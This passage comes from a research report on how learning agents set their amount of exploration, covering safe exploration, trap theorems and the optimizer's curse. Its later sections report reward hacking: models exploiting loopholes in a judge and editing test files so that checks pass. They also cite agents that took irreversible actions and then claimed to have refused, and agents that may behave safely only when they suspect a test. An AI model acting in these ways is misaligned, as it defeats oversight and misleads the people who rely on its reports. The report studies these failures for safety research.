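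One group took propranolol, which blocks some of the receptors for the brain chemical noradrenaline. They picked the bad tree less often than people on a placebo, and chose more consistently when the same trees came up again. A drug that blocks dopamine receptors had no such effect, and neither drug changed people's preference for trees they knew nothing about.

People picked the bad tree more often when they had six choices left than when they had one, but the difference was barely statistically significant. The finding that noradrenaline affects value-free exploration also needs replicating, because each group had only about 20 people.

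In songbirds, researchers have found a brain region that generates much of the variability. A young zebra finch learns to copy an adult's song by trial and error, and its early attempts vary widely. In *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit* (2005), Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee injected a drug that temporarily silenced this region, called LMAN. When the birds sang again, about an hour later, their songs were highly repetitive. The average variability score of a syllable fell from 0.46 to 0.26, and the variability returned by the next day. Silencing a neighbouring region had no significant effect.

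Recordings showed that LMAN neurons fired differently each time a bird repeated its song. But the firing was not completely random, and Ölveczky and colleagues suggest that LMAN may also push the variations towards the song the bird is trying to learn.

*Bidirectional scaling of vocal variability by an avian cortico-basal ganglia circuit* reports that raising LMAN activity made syllables more variable and lowering it made them less variable, without changing their average features. Adult males sing more consistently to a female than when alone. According to *Natural Changes in Brain Temperature Underlie Variations in Song Tempo*, damage to LMAN removes this difference.

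These birds show that a learning system can keep its source of variation separate from the skill it is learning, and reduce the variation when it needs to perform well. AlphaZero's designers similarly added noise during training but not during matches. The bird experiments don't show how much noise is best, or whether a machine would learn a different task faster with a separate noise source.

### How artificial agents set the amount

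The simplest way to set the amount of exploration is to fix a schedule in advance. In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) trained agents for a million steps and lowered ε, the probability of acting at random, linearly from 1 to 0.01 over the first 250,000. At step 125,000, such an agent acts at random about half the time, whether or not it has learned anything. Exploration-Distillation likewise lowers its novelty bonus over four rounds. The theorems on cooling show why a fixed schedule is risky when the designer doesn't know how hard the task is.

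An agent can instead tie its noise to recent progress, for example by raising the noise scale when its average reward over the last hundred choices has stopped improving. People do something similar when learning to reach for a target. *Age-dependent predictors of effective reinforcement motor learning across childhood* reports that, among 298 children and 87 adults, older participants varied their movements more after a failure, which helped them find the rewarded area. But an agent using this rule can't tell whether it is stuck or has finished learning. Its rewards level off whether it has settled on the wrong plan or the right one, and the rule adds noise in both cases.

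Agent57, an Atari-playing program, uses a second learner to set the amount of exploration (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020). The program trains 32 policies together, each giving the novelty bonus a different weight in its training reward. One policy gives the bonus no weight and learns only from points, while those with a larger weight explore more. The policies also differ in their discount factor. Before each game, the second learner, a bandit algorithm, picks a policy, and the points from that game are the algorithm's reward. The best policy changes as the agent learns, so the algorithm uses only the last 160 games, an average of five per policy. It also picks a policy at random half the time.

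A test in an empty room shows why the size of the novelty bonus matters. The agent gets a point for stepping on a coin, which ends the game. A policy with no bonus should go straight for the coin, while one with a large bonus does best by avoiding the coin and visiting the rest of the room.

On the games Gravitar and Jamesbond, exploratory policies did best at first, and policies that put more weight on points did best later. On Hero, a large bonus remained best almost throughout. A single schedule would therefore have worked badly for some of these games.

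Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement-learning agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games, compared with 51 for the agent it was based on. The second learner accounts for only part of the improvement, since Badia and colleagues also used separate networks for points and bonuses and trained on longer sequences of play. When they added a second learner to an agent without novelty bonuses, the number of games above the benchmark rose from 52 to 54. In that agent, the second learner could choose only the discount factor, so some of its benefit comes from adjusting how far ahead the agent looks.

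The second learner also rates a policy only by the points it scores in the current game. If exploring teaches the agent something that helps it score in a later game, that benefit doesn't count toward the exploratory policy's rating. In a game where no policy has scored yet, the learner has no basis for choosing between policies.

Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to pass the benchmark on the last remaining game. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) built on Agent57's design and greatly reduced the experience required.

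An agent can also learn how much to explore without any bonus or schedule. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), researchers trained an agent with a memory of earlier rounds purely for reward, on bandit problems that repeated for a while before changing. With three options and problems that lasted 30 episodes on average, the agent learned to explore and earned more reward than Thompson sampling. Its performance dropped sharply when the problems changed sooner, and with too little memory it didn't learn to explore at all. Retrying B was worthwhile under the same conditions, when the agent had enough choices left and could use what it learned.

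*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models that search for information. The model makes several attempts at a task and can see its earlier ones. The trainer can ignore the rewards of some early attempts, so the model isn't penalized for a poor first attempt that helps it later.

### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

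Lidayan and colleagues trained their agents to compare them with people. They had 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults play Crafter, the survival game on which Craftax is based, for up to 20 minutes. None of the players had seen the game before, and the researchers gave them no goal or score. The researchers measured how much of the map each player saw and how many achievements, such as making a pickaxe, each player reached.

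One group of agents received a reward for each achievement. Two other groups received only bonuses. One group's bonus, NovelD, rewarded moving from familiar to unfamiliar situations, and the other's, APT, rewarded reaching varied situations. A fourth group acted at random.

Adults explored further than both kinds of bonus-driven agent on every measure. Children did about as well as NovelD, except that they covered more of the map. The random agents did worst on almost every measure. Adults took about 2,700 actions on average. After that many actions, the trained agents were still scheduled to act at random 99% of the time.

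Lidayan and colleagues also tested whether better explorers scored higher on three quantities:

- Entropy measures how evenly a player's time is spread over different situations.
- Information gain rewards new combinations of situation and action. The total for a combination tried N times is ln(1 + N), so the first try adds 0.69 and the tenth only about 0.1.
- Empowerment measures a player's control over what happens next. Four actions with four different, predictable results give two bits, while four actions with the same result give none.

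Among adults, entropy, empowerment and information gain all rose with the number of achievements. Among children, entropy and empowerment did, but information gain didn't, perhaps because children tried many actions that had no effect. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment grew steadily. The researchers suggest that an agent might benefit from pursuing entropy first and empowerment later.

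These correlations don't show that people were seeking any of the three. An achievement can raise entropy whatever the player's motive. For example, making a pickaxe adds a new item to the player's inventory, which the researchers counted as part of the situation. The researchers also found that children who talked to themselves about goals reached more achievements, but only ten children spoke enough to include, and success may have prompted the talk.

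Adults may also have done better because of what they already knew. Most had played video games and could guess that a tree gives wood, whereas the agents had to learn this from scratch. A designer therefore can't tell from the comparison whether to improve an agent's bonus or its starting knowledge. Training an agent to seek empowerment would test whether a better bonus helps, but the researchers didn't do so because empowerment takes too much computation at that scale.

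## When an untried plan can do lasting harm

Regret analysis treats a bad trial as a loss that later choices can make up for. If plan B fails, the agent gets nothing that time and chooses again. But a robot that tries a new route and falls down a stairwell doesn't get another choice, and a software agent that deletes the only copy of a database can't restore it by working well afterwards. An amount of exploration that suits plans A and B may be far too much when one trial can do lasting harm.

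Suppose an agent correctly scores a disastrous plan ten noise scales below the best one. With Gumbel noise, it picks the disastrous plan about once in 22,000 decisions. Those odds were too low to be much use for retrying plan B. Over 100,000 decisions, however, the chance of picking the disastrous plan at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/22,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.99

| Gap below the best plan, in noise scales | Chance per decision | Chance of at least one pick in 100,000 decisions |
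|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 149 | practically certain |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 99% |
| 15 | 1 in 3.3 million | 3% |
| 20 | 1 in 485 million | 0.02% |

A gap of 15 is less safe when an agent has many bad plans to choose from. If a thousand disastrous plans each score 15 noise scales below the best, the agent picks one of them about once in 3,300 decisions. Gaussian or uniform noise would make such picks rarer or impossible, but only if the disastrous plans score low before noise is added.

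### Removing a plan or lowering its score

A designer who knows that a plan is disastrous can remove it from the list before the agent adds noise. The chance of picking it is then exactly zero, whatever the noise scale and however many decisions the agent makes. A low score does not guarantee this. If someone doubles the noise scale to make the agent explore more, a score gap of ten noise scales becomes five, and the chance of picking the plan rises from 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 149. A novelty bonus can also override a low score. UCB1, for example, tries every plan once before comparing them. If a neural network produces the scores, training it on other plans may also change the disastrous plan's score.

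If the noise acts on the movement itself, the designer has to check the plan after the noise is added, or limit the noise. For example, a robot arm may have an approved plan to stop 2 cm from a wall, but noise of up to 3 cm can push it into the wall.

*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) takes the second course, for problems in which the reward is a linear function of the action. When the agent can't yet tell which other actions are safe, it mixes a small random part into a baseline action. The weight of the random part must stay below

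α × r₁ / (S + r₂)

where the baseline's reward lies between r₁ and r₂, the random part can do no worse than −S, and α is the fraction of the baseline's reward that the agent may give up. If the baseline always earns 0.5, S is 1 and α is 10%, the limit is 0.033. Even the worst random draw then leaves a reward of 0.45, which is exactly 90% of the baseline's.

Robotics researchers call a filter on hazardous actions a safety shield. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shields as an established way to prevent collisions during learning, but one that often needs several robots or special hardware. Its own method uses simple geometric rules. When the robot stops making progress, it replays successful parts of a demonstration to get moving again without random actions.

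A filter can only remove plans that someone has recognised as harmful, so it doesn't remove plans whose effects nobody knows. Exploration is meant to try those plans.

### The trap theorem

An agent might face two identical doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, with no way back from either. No method can guarantee a good result, because the agent can't tell the doors apart without opening one. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

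Most learning theory avoids the problem of lasting harm by assuming that the agent can always recover, for example because it restarts at regular intervals. Some work instead compares the agent's performance with the best it could still achieve from its current position. By that standard, an agent trapped behind the wrong door counts as performing optimally, because all its remaining options are equally bad.

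Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that even asymptotic optimality, a lenient standard, leads agents into traps. An agent is asymptotically optimal if the value of its policy eventually approaches the best value available from its current position. This must happen with probability 1 in every computable environment, meaning every world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. The theorem also assumes that the real world contains no "Heaven", a course of action that leads to nearly the maximum reward forever.

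The proof starts by showing that such an agent has to try everything, over and over:

1. Suppose the agent carries out some plan only five times in a kind of situation that keeps recurring.
2. Now imagine a second world that has matched the real one so far, but in which a sixth try would bring the maximum reward forever. A program could calculate this world's probabilities too, so the guarantee covers it.
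3. The agent never makes the sixth try, so it behaves identically in both worlds. In the second world it keeps passing up the maximum reward, and because the real world has no Heaven, what it gets instead stays clearly lower. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the second world, which contradicts the guarantee.
4. So the agent must repeat every plan without end, including any that could destroy it. If each attempt is fatal with a probability of at least 1%, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts.

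This reverses the decoy argument about greedy choice. The agent must explore if the neglected plan is best in some possible world, however unlikely that world is.

The agent can avoid destruction only if destruction becomes inaccessible, meaning the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with even a small fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. They accept that this is no loss for a chess program, but argue that an advanced agent in the real world could become unable to destroy itself only by losing many other abilities, citing mental hospitals, where even a pen can be dangerous. Agents that are optimal only on average over time face almost the same result.

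The theorem puts no limit on how long an agent takes to reach a trap, so this may take far longer than the agent's working life. The theorem also applies only to agents with a very strong guarantee, which the practical agents in earlier sections lack. Epsilon-greedy choice, for example, isn't asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, because it can miss effects that appear only at increasingly rare moments.

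An agent that simply maximises expected reward under its beliefs may also stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which action 0 always pays 0.5. Action 1 pays either nothing forever, with a probability of one half, or nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. There is a 25% chance that it pays 1 from the very first step. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 once at the start and then keeping whichever action looks better is worth

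0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.59

which beats the 0.5 from never trying it. But if action 1 still pays nothing at step 100, the chance that it will never pay rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent settles for action 0. It may be giving up the maximum reward forever, and it has no guarantee of optimality, but stopping is sensible given what it believes.

Cohen and colleagues leave open how well an agent can be guaranteed to perform without running into traps. The strongest guarantee they could find for general environments is that the agent eventually does at least as well as a mentor who does the exploring. Other researchers limit exploration by assuming more about the world.

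### Conservative bandits

A company that wants to test new versions of its website may not be able to afford losing more than 10% of its revenue at any point. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, express this with a baseline policy, the behaviour already known to be acceptable. After every choice, the agent must satisfy

total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × what the baseline would have earned

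where α is 0.1 for the company and rewards are averages, ignoring luck. The amount by which the left side exceeds the right is the agent's budget for exploring.

Conservative UCB first finds the option with the highest upper-confidence total. It then estimates what the budget would be after taking that option, using the low end of the plausible range for each uncertain average. If the estimate is zero or more, it takes the option. Otherwise it uses the baseline, which adds to the budget.

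Plan A is the baseline, and each choice of A adds 0.05 to the budget. As far as the agent knows, B's average could be as low as 0, in which case trying B would subtract 0.45. The agent therefore has to choose A nine times before it first tries B. At that rate, the hundred or so tries of B needed to tell the two plans apart could take around a thousand choices in total, though the agent can try B more often as B's successes raise the lowest average the agent has to allow for.

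Wu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent meets the limit at every step. The extra regret is at most proportional to K/(αμ₀), ignoring logarithmic factors, where K is the number of alternatives and μ₀ is the baseline's average reward. Halving α doubles this bound. Building up the whole budget before exploring would instead multiply the entire regret bound by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the example. They also prove that no method can avoid extra regret of roughly this kind in the worst case.

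In the simulations, the baseline paid 0.5 on average, one alternative 0.6 and three others 0.4. With α at 0.1, Conservative UCB eventually did almost as well as ordinary UCB. Another method, which had to meet the limit only at the end, had lower regret but broke the limit in the early rounds.

The rule protects the agent's total reward, but it doesn't necessarily prevent disasters. An agent that has chosen A 100,000 times has a budget of 5,000, enough for about 11,000 failures of B in a row. The theory also assumes that every average reward is between 0 and 1, so it can't represent an option much worse than one that always fails. Because the limit applies to averages, bad luck can push the actual reward below it. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards the agent actually receives, for uses such as health care and investment.

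A more basic problem arises when actions change the agent's situation. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that an exploratory policy may leave the agent in a state from which even the baseline policy does badly. For example, a robot that has tipped over can't make up the lost reward by returning to its usual gait.

### Expanding outward from known safe settings

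Engineers often have to tune a machine that a bad setting could break. Safe Bayesian optimisation starts from settings known to be safe and tests a new one only if it can infer from the results so far that it is safe. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates how well each setting will work and how uncertain that estimate is.

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied the best-known method, SafeOpt, to small drones. From the settings it estimates to be safe, SafeOpt selects those that might be the best and those that might show further settings to be safe. It then tests the one whose outcome is most uncertain.

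Suppose the drone's performance must stay above 0, and performance can change by at most 2 for each unit of change in a setting. If the model predicts with high confidence that a setting of 2.0 scores at least 0.6, then every setting from 1.7 to 2.3 is safe. If a test then shows that 2.3 scores at least 0.4, the safe region extends to 2.5, so the agent can expand the region by testing only settings already known to be safe.

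*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves that, under the model's assumptions, the method eventually explores all the settings it can safely reach. But the best setting may lie beyond a range of unsafe ones. In *GoSafe* (2021), SafeOpt tuned the controller of a swinging pendulum and settled on the best setting within its initial region. GoSafe found a better setting outside that region because it could test uncertain settings and switch to a safe backup controller when it was close to violating a safety constraint.

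The guarantee also depends on the model being right. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) cites a 2019 study in which badly chosen model settings led to safety violations. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) shows that classic methods can become too optimistic when measurements occasionally contain very large errors. The paper's method estimates the errors from sampled scenarios and kept a Franka robot arm within its safety limit while performance improved.

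SafeOpt is hard to use with many settings because it works from a finite list of candidates, and ten values for each of six settings already make a million combinations. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) says that even a moderate number of settings can be very challenging.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) presents a method that, much like conservative bandits, compares new options with existing practice and returns to this "standard of care" when a new option might do worse. In tests on film ratings and chemical reactions, the method kept violations below the allowed rate, while ordinary Bayesian optimisation far exceeded it. When the researchers tolerated slightly worse results, the method fell back less often and found better options.

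### Limits on expected harm

For agents that act over many steps, researchers often measure harm separately from reward. Each step gets a harm score as well as a reward, and the expected total harm score for an episode must not exceed a limit d. This limit applies while the agent is still learning.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give the agent a cautious policy that it can fall back on at any time. Before each step, their method SOOPER adds up

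- the cost so far in the episode,
- the predicted cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy, and
- a penalty for the model's uncertainty along the way.

If the total is below d, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over. Suppose d is 1, the cost so far is 0.3 and the predicted cost is 0.4. The agent may go ahead with an uncertainty penalty of 0.2, but not with one of 0.4. Uncertainty makes a real action less attractive, the opposite of a novelty bonus.

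The agent still gets novelty bonuses when it practises in a learned model of the world, where it can try dangerous actions without doing real harm. Each imagined episode ends at the point where the cautious policy would take over. The agent then receives a conservative estimate of the reward that policy would have collected, so it learns to avoid triggering the takeover when it can safely do better.

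In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) deal with uncertainty by drawing many possible models of the world and requiring the plan to respect the limit in all of them. This works if at least one of the models is close to the truth. If each has a 1% chance of being close, the agent needs about 458 models to be 99% sure that at least one is, since 0.99^458 is about 0.01. The formal guarantee can require many more, but far fewer were enough in their experiments. Their method also explores only when the best-looking plan would yield too little information.

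Both groups prove that the limit holds in every episode with high probability, and report safe learning on real robots as well as in simulation. The proofs require a good deal of prior knowledge. The true dynamics must lie within known bounds of the initial model, and a single policy must be safe in every world within those bounds. Vignola and colleagues say that without such assumptions no policy can be certified as safe.

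An expected-cost limit also allows rare disasters. If the limit permits an average of one disaster per thousand episodes, an agent that runs for 100,000 episodes can cause a hundred disasters and stay within it. The designer therefore has to set the limit for the agent's whole working life. The limit also doesn't protect against any harm that the cost function omits.

### Asking a supervisor

An agent can avoid testing an unfamiliar action if someone else already knows what it does. Cohen and colleagues' Mentee agent leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from watching, and the rate of these handovers falls towards zero.

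Mentee, an agent that explores by handing control to a mentor, was tested in a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor's actions, but it can still cause a disaster while exploiting if it wrongly rates a dangerous plan as good.

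Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study when an agent has to ask for help. In their model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. Small risks compound, so an agent that takes a 99.99% safe action 100,000 times has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

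One rule is to follow a learned policy in familiar situations and ask a mentor in unfamiliar ones. A situation is familiar if it is close to an earlier one in which the mentor chose the action that the agent now proposes. The rule assumes local generalization, which means that if the agent borrows the mentor's choice from another situation, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from that of the right choice by at most L times the distance between the two situations. If L is 1 and the maximum distance is 0.001, each mistake adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk. Asking the mentor limits the added risk from each mistake, and an ordinary learning algorithm limits the number of mistakes.

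The assumption isn't enough by itself. Suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and the agent learns nothing about the correct action in one section by asking in another. With L at 1, a wrong action can add an average risk of only 1 in 40,000. If the agent asks 1,000 times in a million steps, it has to guess in at least 90% of the sections, and about 450,000 of its guesses will be wrong. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 1 in 77,000, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. Plaut and colleagues use ever larger versions of this problem to prove that, in the worst case, an agent must either keep asking at a constant rate or face near-certain catastrophe.

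If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, both the rate at which the agent asks for help and its total extra risk compared with the mentor shrink towards zero as the number of steps grows.

The 2025 follow-up extends this to agents that also pursue reward. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most T + 1 times its extra risk, where T is the number of steps. The bound grows with T because the agent can lose all its remaining reward, up to 1 per step, after one irreversible mistake. If the extra risk shrinks as T grows, the average loss per step shrinks too. The researchers know of no earlier result showing that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient when mistakes are permanent and situations never repeat exactly.

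They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The number of questions grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million steps would take about 32,000 questions with one dimension and 530,000 with ten. The agent also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and nobody knows how to build a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations.

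### Robots and software agents that can ask

Practical systems learn from examples when to ask for help. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to recognise and avoid states they couldn't escape on their own, such as having pushed an object off a table, and to call for help if they entered one. These robots needed fewer interventions than robots trained with earlier methods. This kind of help works only when a person can undo the damage.

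*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a robot that learns from 134 recorded episodes of simulated tunnel exploration. The training lowers the estimated value of actions outside the recorded data, so the robot doesn't choose one merely because it has overestimated its value. Because the robot learns from recordings, it also makes no new mistakes during training.

Software agents built on language models often fail to ask questions even when they can. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) found that most frontier agents tended to form wrong beliefs and deliver plausible but incorrect work without asking. Rewarding a 32-billion-parameter model for asking necessary questions and few unnecessary ones improved both its questions and its results, including in areas outside its training.

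In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026), a coding agent consulted a human in only 2 of 64 trials, even though its instructions left out details. This may have been reasonable, because the agent could infer much of what was missing from examples and did about equally well without access to a human.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests the more dangerous case with 263 pairs of tasks in closed test environments. Some agents carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. An apology or refusal in the final message is no evidence that the agent held back, so a safety test has to check what changed in the environment.

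### Exploring in simulation and acting without noise

A simpler compromise is to let the agent explore in simulation, where mistakes do no damage, and switch off the noise before real use. AlphaZero's root noise and Exploration-Distillation's separate explorers follow the same idea. *SLAC* (2025) describes a robot that first learns a set of useful movements in simulation. The reward in simulation encourages exploration but penalizes large or sudden movements, collisions and excessive force. The robot then uses those movements to learn its task on real hardware, so even its early attempts are fairly gentle.

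The simulation has to resemble reality in the ways that matter for safety. Wendl and colleagues' proof allows for a gap between the two, but only if the designer knows how large it can be. For language-model agents, the gap also depends on whether the agent takes the simulation seriously. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tested twelve agents on household hazards. Unless told that the scene was real, the agents often called a baby in the images a doll and went on with the task. Safe behaviour in a simulator can also mislead, since an agent might be careful only because it suspects a test.

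Acting without noise also assumes that rewards stay the same. Suppose an agent has chosen plan A a thousand times, with a reward of 0.5 each time, and plan B has a score of 0.4. A's reward then drops to 0.3. If the agent uses a running average, A's score takes another thousand choices to fall to B's. With a learning rate of 0.1, seven choices are enough. But if A's reward stays at 0.5 and B's rises to 0.9, the agent won't discover the improvement with either method, because it no longer tries B.

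The designer can update the simulation with data from normal operation and let the agent explore in it again. This works for changes the agent meets during its usual work, such as a more slippery floor on its normal route. But the data can't show that a road the agent never takes has become safe, or that a bridge it never crosses has become weak. Detecting those changes requires a small real trial, a sensor or a person to check.

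### The case against standing still

All these limits rely on some behaviour that people already consider safe, and the evidence for its safety may be weaker than it looks. If a plan has caused no disasters in 1,000 tries, its true disaster rate could be as high as 0.3%, since a plan with that rate has about a 5% chance of causing none in 1,000 tries. At that rate, another 100,000 tries would cause about 300 disasters. In that case, always choosing the familiar plan could be more dangerous than carefully trying another.

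A good safety record on familiar tasks may also be weak evidence of safety on new ones. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compared agents that imitated a safe teacher with agents that imitated a teacher who ignored safety. In experiments with a simulated quadcopter and a language-model agent for customer management, the two kinds of teacher were similarly easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe teacher was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks. An agent's skills may therefore transfer to a new task better than its caution, so a baseline policy that was safe on past tasks may not be safe on new ones.

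Refusing to explore can also do irreversible harm. If an untried treatment would save one more patient in a hundred, a hospital that never tests it loses 1,000 patients it could have saved out of every 100,000. No single decision looks disastrous, and the loss never appears in the records, as with the agent stuck on plan A.

Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising a child. Parents arrange a child's surroundings so that most mistakes are recoverable, accepting the risk of a broken arm but not of a broken neck. Meanwhile, the child learns enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to try. The comparison supports plenty of exploration where people can repair the damage, but it assumes that parents know which injuries heal.

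## When the score itself is wrong

So far, this report has assumed that a high score means a good plan, apart from errors that more experience would correct. But picking the plan with the highest score favours plans whose scores overestimate their value. If the reward itself is flawed, more experience reinforces the mistake instead of correcting it.

### The winner's curse

Suppose ten plans are equally good, and the agent's score for each contains an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero. On average, the highest score overstates its plan's value by about 1.5 standard deviations of the error. This average overstatement is about 0.85 standard deviations with three plans and 2.5 with a hundred. If every plan is worth 0.5 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, an agent that picks the highest-scoring of a hundred plans will, on average, pick one with a score of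 about 0.75.

The effect is known as the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the version that affects decisions. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that when scores are unbiased, the highest score does not underestimate its plan's value on average. The chosen plan's score is at least as high as the truly best plan's, and its true value is no higher. The chosen plan's score minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best plan, which averages zero because the scores are unbiased.

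The problem is worst when the plans are equally good. If one plan is far better than the rest, it nearly always wins, and its score is right on average. Errors that all the scores share also do less damage, because they don't change which plan scores highest.

Smith and Winkler propose pulling each score towards what the agent would have expected beforehand, much as Oren and colleagues' rule shrinks uncertain advantages in Go and chess. This corrects the agent's expectations and also changes its choice when some scores are less reliable than others. Ben-Haim objects that the agent needs probability distributions for the true values and the errors, and may have no good source for them.

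### Hidden errors and added noise

Noise added to the scores also makes the highest total too high, but the agent can correct for this because it has the random numbers it added. If a plan has a score of 0.5 and a noise draw of 0.3, the agent can subtract the 0.3 after choosing, but not an unknown error in the 0.5.

Adding noise reduces the hidden overstatement. Suppose the agent adds a normal noise draw, with the same standard deviation as the errors, to the score of each of the ten equal plans. The winning total is then too high by 2.18 standard deviations of the error on average, half from noise and half from error. After subtracting the noise, the agent overestimates its plan by 1.09 standard deviations instead of 1.54, because some plans now win through a high noise draw rather than a high error. When the plans differ in value, the noise also makes the agent pick worse ones more often.

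An agent that carries out an overrated plan normally gets less reward than it predicted and lowers the plan's score. This correction fails if the reward is also wrong. Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward whenever its camera detects no dirt. Covering the camera brings full reward every time, so the robot's high score for that plan accurately predicts the reward. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for gaining reward without doing what the designer wanted.

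### How exploration finds a loophole

A loophole in the reward is reinforced only if the agent tries it. Exploration can therefore lead the agent to make a habit of exploiting a previously harmless flaw, by the same process that lets it discover a good plan.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this on language models. When a program can't check an answer, developers often use a second language model as the judge. Some judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. Lyu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO for 300 steps, with such a judge as the only source of reward. They followed 14 known loopholes and calculated each one's exposure before training:

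exposure = answers per step × share of answers that use the loophole × share of those the judge accepts

Each step had 256 answers. At first, a loophole that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step, while one that appears in 0.3% of answers and fools the judge 90% of the time earns about 0.7.

The original model used a loophole in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and three training runs that started from a comparison model without planted loopholes led to no exploitation. The researchers therefore planted each loophole in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples in an earlier round of fine-tuning. They counted a loophole as exploited when the share of test answers that used it and were wrong but accepted by the judge rose by at least five percentage points and stayed there at the next check.

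This happened in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 on easy ones. In all 12 runs where it happened, the first loophole the model exploited was the one with the highest exposure, but it was the one that fooled the judge most often in only six. In the 24 runs with the main four judges, the model exploited none of the loopholes planted at 0.3%, 2 of 112 at 1.2% and 7 of 112 at 4%. This trend fell just short of statistical significance, partly because each run produces only one or two exploits.

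GRPO compares answers within a group, so an accepted answer gets a larger advantage when the judge accepts fewer of the others. If the judge accepts only one answer in eight, that answer gets seven times the advantage it would get if the judge accepted seven. A loophole is therefore worth most on problems the model can't yet solve, and developers most want exploration on those same problems.

Lyu and colleagues varied how often the model tried each loophole at the start of training, but not how much it explored, since they kept the sampling temperature at 1. Their result is still relevant to exploration, because anything that makes a loophole more common in the sampled answers raises its exposure. A bonus for rare methods would do this if the judge accepted the loophole, since a lone cheating answer would count as a rare correct one. They did not test such a bonus.

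Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) also varied the starting point in *Countdown-Code*. Their models had to combine given numbers to reach a target. They could edit both the problem file and the test file, so they could earn the reward by solving the problem, changing the target or making the test always pass. With reward training alone, two of eight models learned to cheat.

The researchers then took the models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. All of these solutions had passed the test, about 1.2% of them by cheating. After further reward training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated over 96% of the time, though Llama3.1-8B still almost never did. In a separate experiment with 2,000 examples, cheating began sooner when 10% or 20% of the examples involved cheating than when 5% did.

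*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes training runs that varied in randomness, with sampling temperatures of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. The reward was computed from the model's own token entropy. In all three runs, the model's answers collapsed to very short ones. This is weak evidence about rare loopholes, because a flaw that models reach at all three temperatures probably takes little exploration to find.

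Agents with a memory can find loopholes without any change to their weights. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played series of text games that contained a planted exploit. Three of five models used it, often only after several wins and losses, and they were much more likely to use it again after the first time. This suggests that exploration matters, but the experiment didn't vary exploration.

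Exploring less would leave more loopholes undiscovered, but also more good plans. Developers can instead search for loopholes before training. Lyu and colleagues needed only 4,000 sampled answers per starting model, plus a test of the judge, to calculate exposure. But fixing one flaw may just expose another. When they blocked the loophole that had dominated an earlier run, the model exploited a different one, starting only 10 or 20 steps later.

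### Quantilizers

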